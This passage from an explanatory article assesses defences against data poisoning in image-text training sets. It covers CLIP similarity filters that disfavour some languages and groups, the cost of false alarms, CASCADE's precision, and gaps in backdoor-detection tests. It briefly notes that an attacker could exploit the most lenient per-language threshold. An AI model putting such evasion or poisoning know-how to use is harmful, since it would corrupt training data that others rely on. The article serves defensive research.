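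CLIP also gives low scores to material it handles poorly. Hong and colleagues audited the filter used to build DataComp-1B, a large training set, by applying it to 12.8 million image-text pairs from the web. The filter keeps the 30% of pairs with the highest similarity scores. In a random sample, 35.5% of pairs had English text. The filter kept 48% of those, which implies that it kept only about 20% of the rest.

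The filter also removed pairs whose text mentioned LGBTQ+ identities more often than pairs that mentioned other identities. Among images with a single face, software labelled 42.1% more as male than as female before filtering, and 63.9% more afterwards. Images labelled as older women passed less often than those labelled as older men. The software can mislabel people, and the groups' images may come from websites with different alt-text practices, so the audit doesn't prove that the way CLIP represents a group caused the group's lower pass rate. The filter is much stricter than most tampering checks would be, but both rank pairs by the same similarity score.

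Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models*, likewise found that CLIP filtering reduced cultural diversity, even with 100 billion examples. A multilingual encoder may not solve the problem. According to *WAON* (2025), which introduces a Japanese image-text dataset, a multilingual CLIP model with an English bias may score pairs about Japanese culture poorly.

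A defender using such scores to look for tampering would therefore tend to suspect honest contributors who write in less common languages or about unfamiliar subjects. Setting a separate threshold for each language could even out the false alarm rates, but an attacker could then write captions in the language with the most lenient threshold.

### What a false alarm costs

Deleting a flagged record makes sense when

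p × (harm from keeping a poisoned record) > (1 − p) × (harm from losing an honest one),

where p is the probability that the record is poisoned. For the 15,000 poisoned pairs in the table, keeping a poisoned pair would have to do more than 11.5 times as much harm as losing an honest one. For the 300, it would have to do about 580 times as much.

A training set can often meet even the second condition, because losing one pair in 3 million makes almost no difference. Filtering with CASCADE lowered ImageNet accuracy by only 1.5 percentage points. Standard benchmarks can miss some of the damage, though. Wang and colleagues found that increasing the training data from 10 billion to 100 billion pairs made no significant difference on common Western-centric benchmarks. But the larger set raised one model's accuracy from 35.9% to 41.7% on a test of recognising where household photos came from, with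 the same amount of computation. The gain probably came from uncommon examples, which a similarity filter is more likely to remove.

Deletions can do more harm in a store that people search. In a medical archive of 100,000 records with ten poisoned ones, an FPR of 5.79% would mean deleting about 5,800 honest records. If a deleted scan were the best match for a patient with a rare disease, the search would return the next closest scan, and the doctor might not know that a better one had existed. A legal archive could lose the one ruling that overturned an earlier decision. Instead of deleting flagged records, the owner could attach a warning to them or withhold them from automated answers until someone has checked them.

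A second check can reduce the number of records to review. Suppose it also catches every poisoned pair, flags 5% of honest ones, and makes errors independently of CASCADE. Flagging only the pairs that fail both checks would cut false alarms among 3 million pairs from 174,000 to about 8,700 and raise precision from 0.17% to 3.3%. Real checks seldom make independent errors, though. A placeholder for a missing photo, for example, might both fail a caption check and look like an outlier.

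Grouping flags by source can provide stronger evidence. If a website supplied 300 honest pairs, CASCADE would flag about 17 of them on average, so flags on all 300 would stand out. The pairs might still be honest, because a catalogue that uses only brand names could be flagged on every page. But an investigator can check one website far more easily than 174,000 unrelated pairs.

### What the tests leave out

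Researchers tested caption checks on poison they had planted themselves using known attacks. Labelled records from confirmed incidents would show whether real attackers leave the same traces. They would also show how many records attackers plant, which determines the precision a defender can expect.

The labels on honest records are uncertain too. *CleanCLIP* (2023) assumes that the copy of CC3M its researchers downloaded in January 2022 was clean. If a detector flagged the 798 birthday-cake pairs that Huang and colleagues suspected of creating a backdoor, the test would count them all as false alarms. Those 798 pairs would make little difference in a test with 15,000 poisoned pairs but a large one in a test with only 300.

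Researchers also need to test detectors on stores with very few poisoned records or none. Testing an attack at such low rates can take a lot of compute. Carlini and Terzis needed about 10,000 GPU-hours to test three backdoor poisoning rates. Testing detection can take much less, because researchers could run CASCADE on many versions of CC3M, each with a different small set of poisoned pairs, without training a new model each time.

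FPR at 100% recall uses a threshold that a real defender couldn't set, because finding it requires knowing which records are poisoned. Curators of web datasets choose their similarity thresholds in advance, but to improve the trained model's performance rather than to catch a given share of poison. LAION-400M used 0.3 and the English part of LAION-5B used 0.28. DataComp's rule of keeping the top 30% gave a threshold of 0.281 with one CLIP model and 0.243 with a second, so a threshold chosen for one encoder may be wrong for another.

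Chen and colleagues also tested CASCADE on five attacks at poisoning rates of 0.3% to 0.6%. They reported that it caught more than 98% of poisoned pairs, but they did not give the false positive rates for this test. A more realistic test would set the threshold using one dataset and one group of attacks, apply it unchanged to other datasets and attacks, and report both the poisoned records missed and the honest ones flagged.
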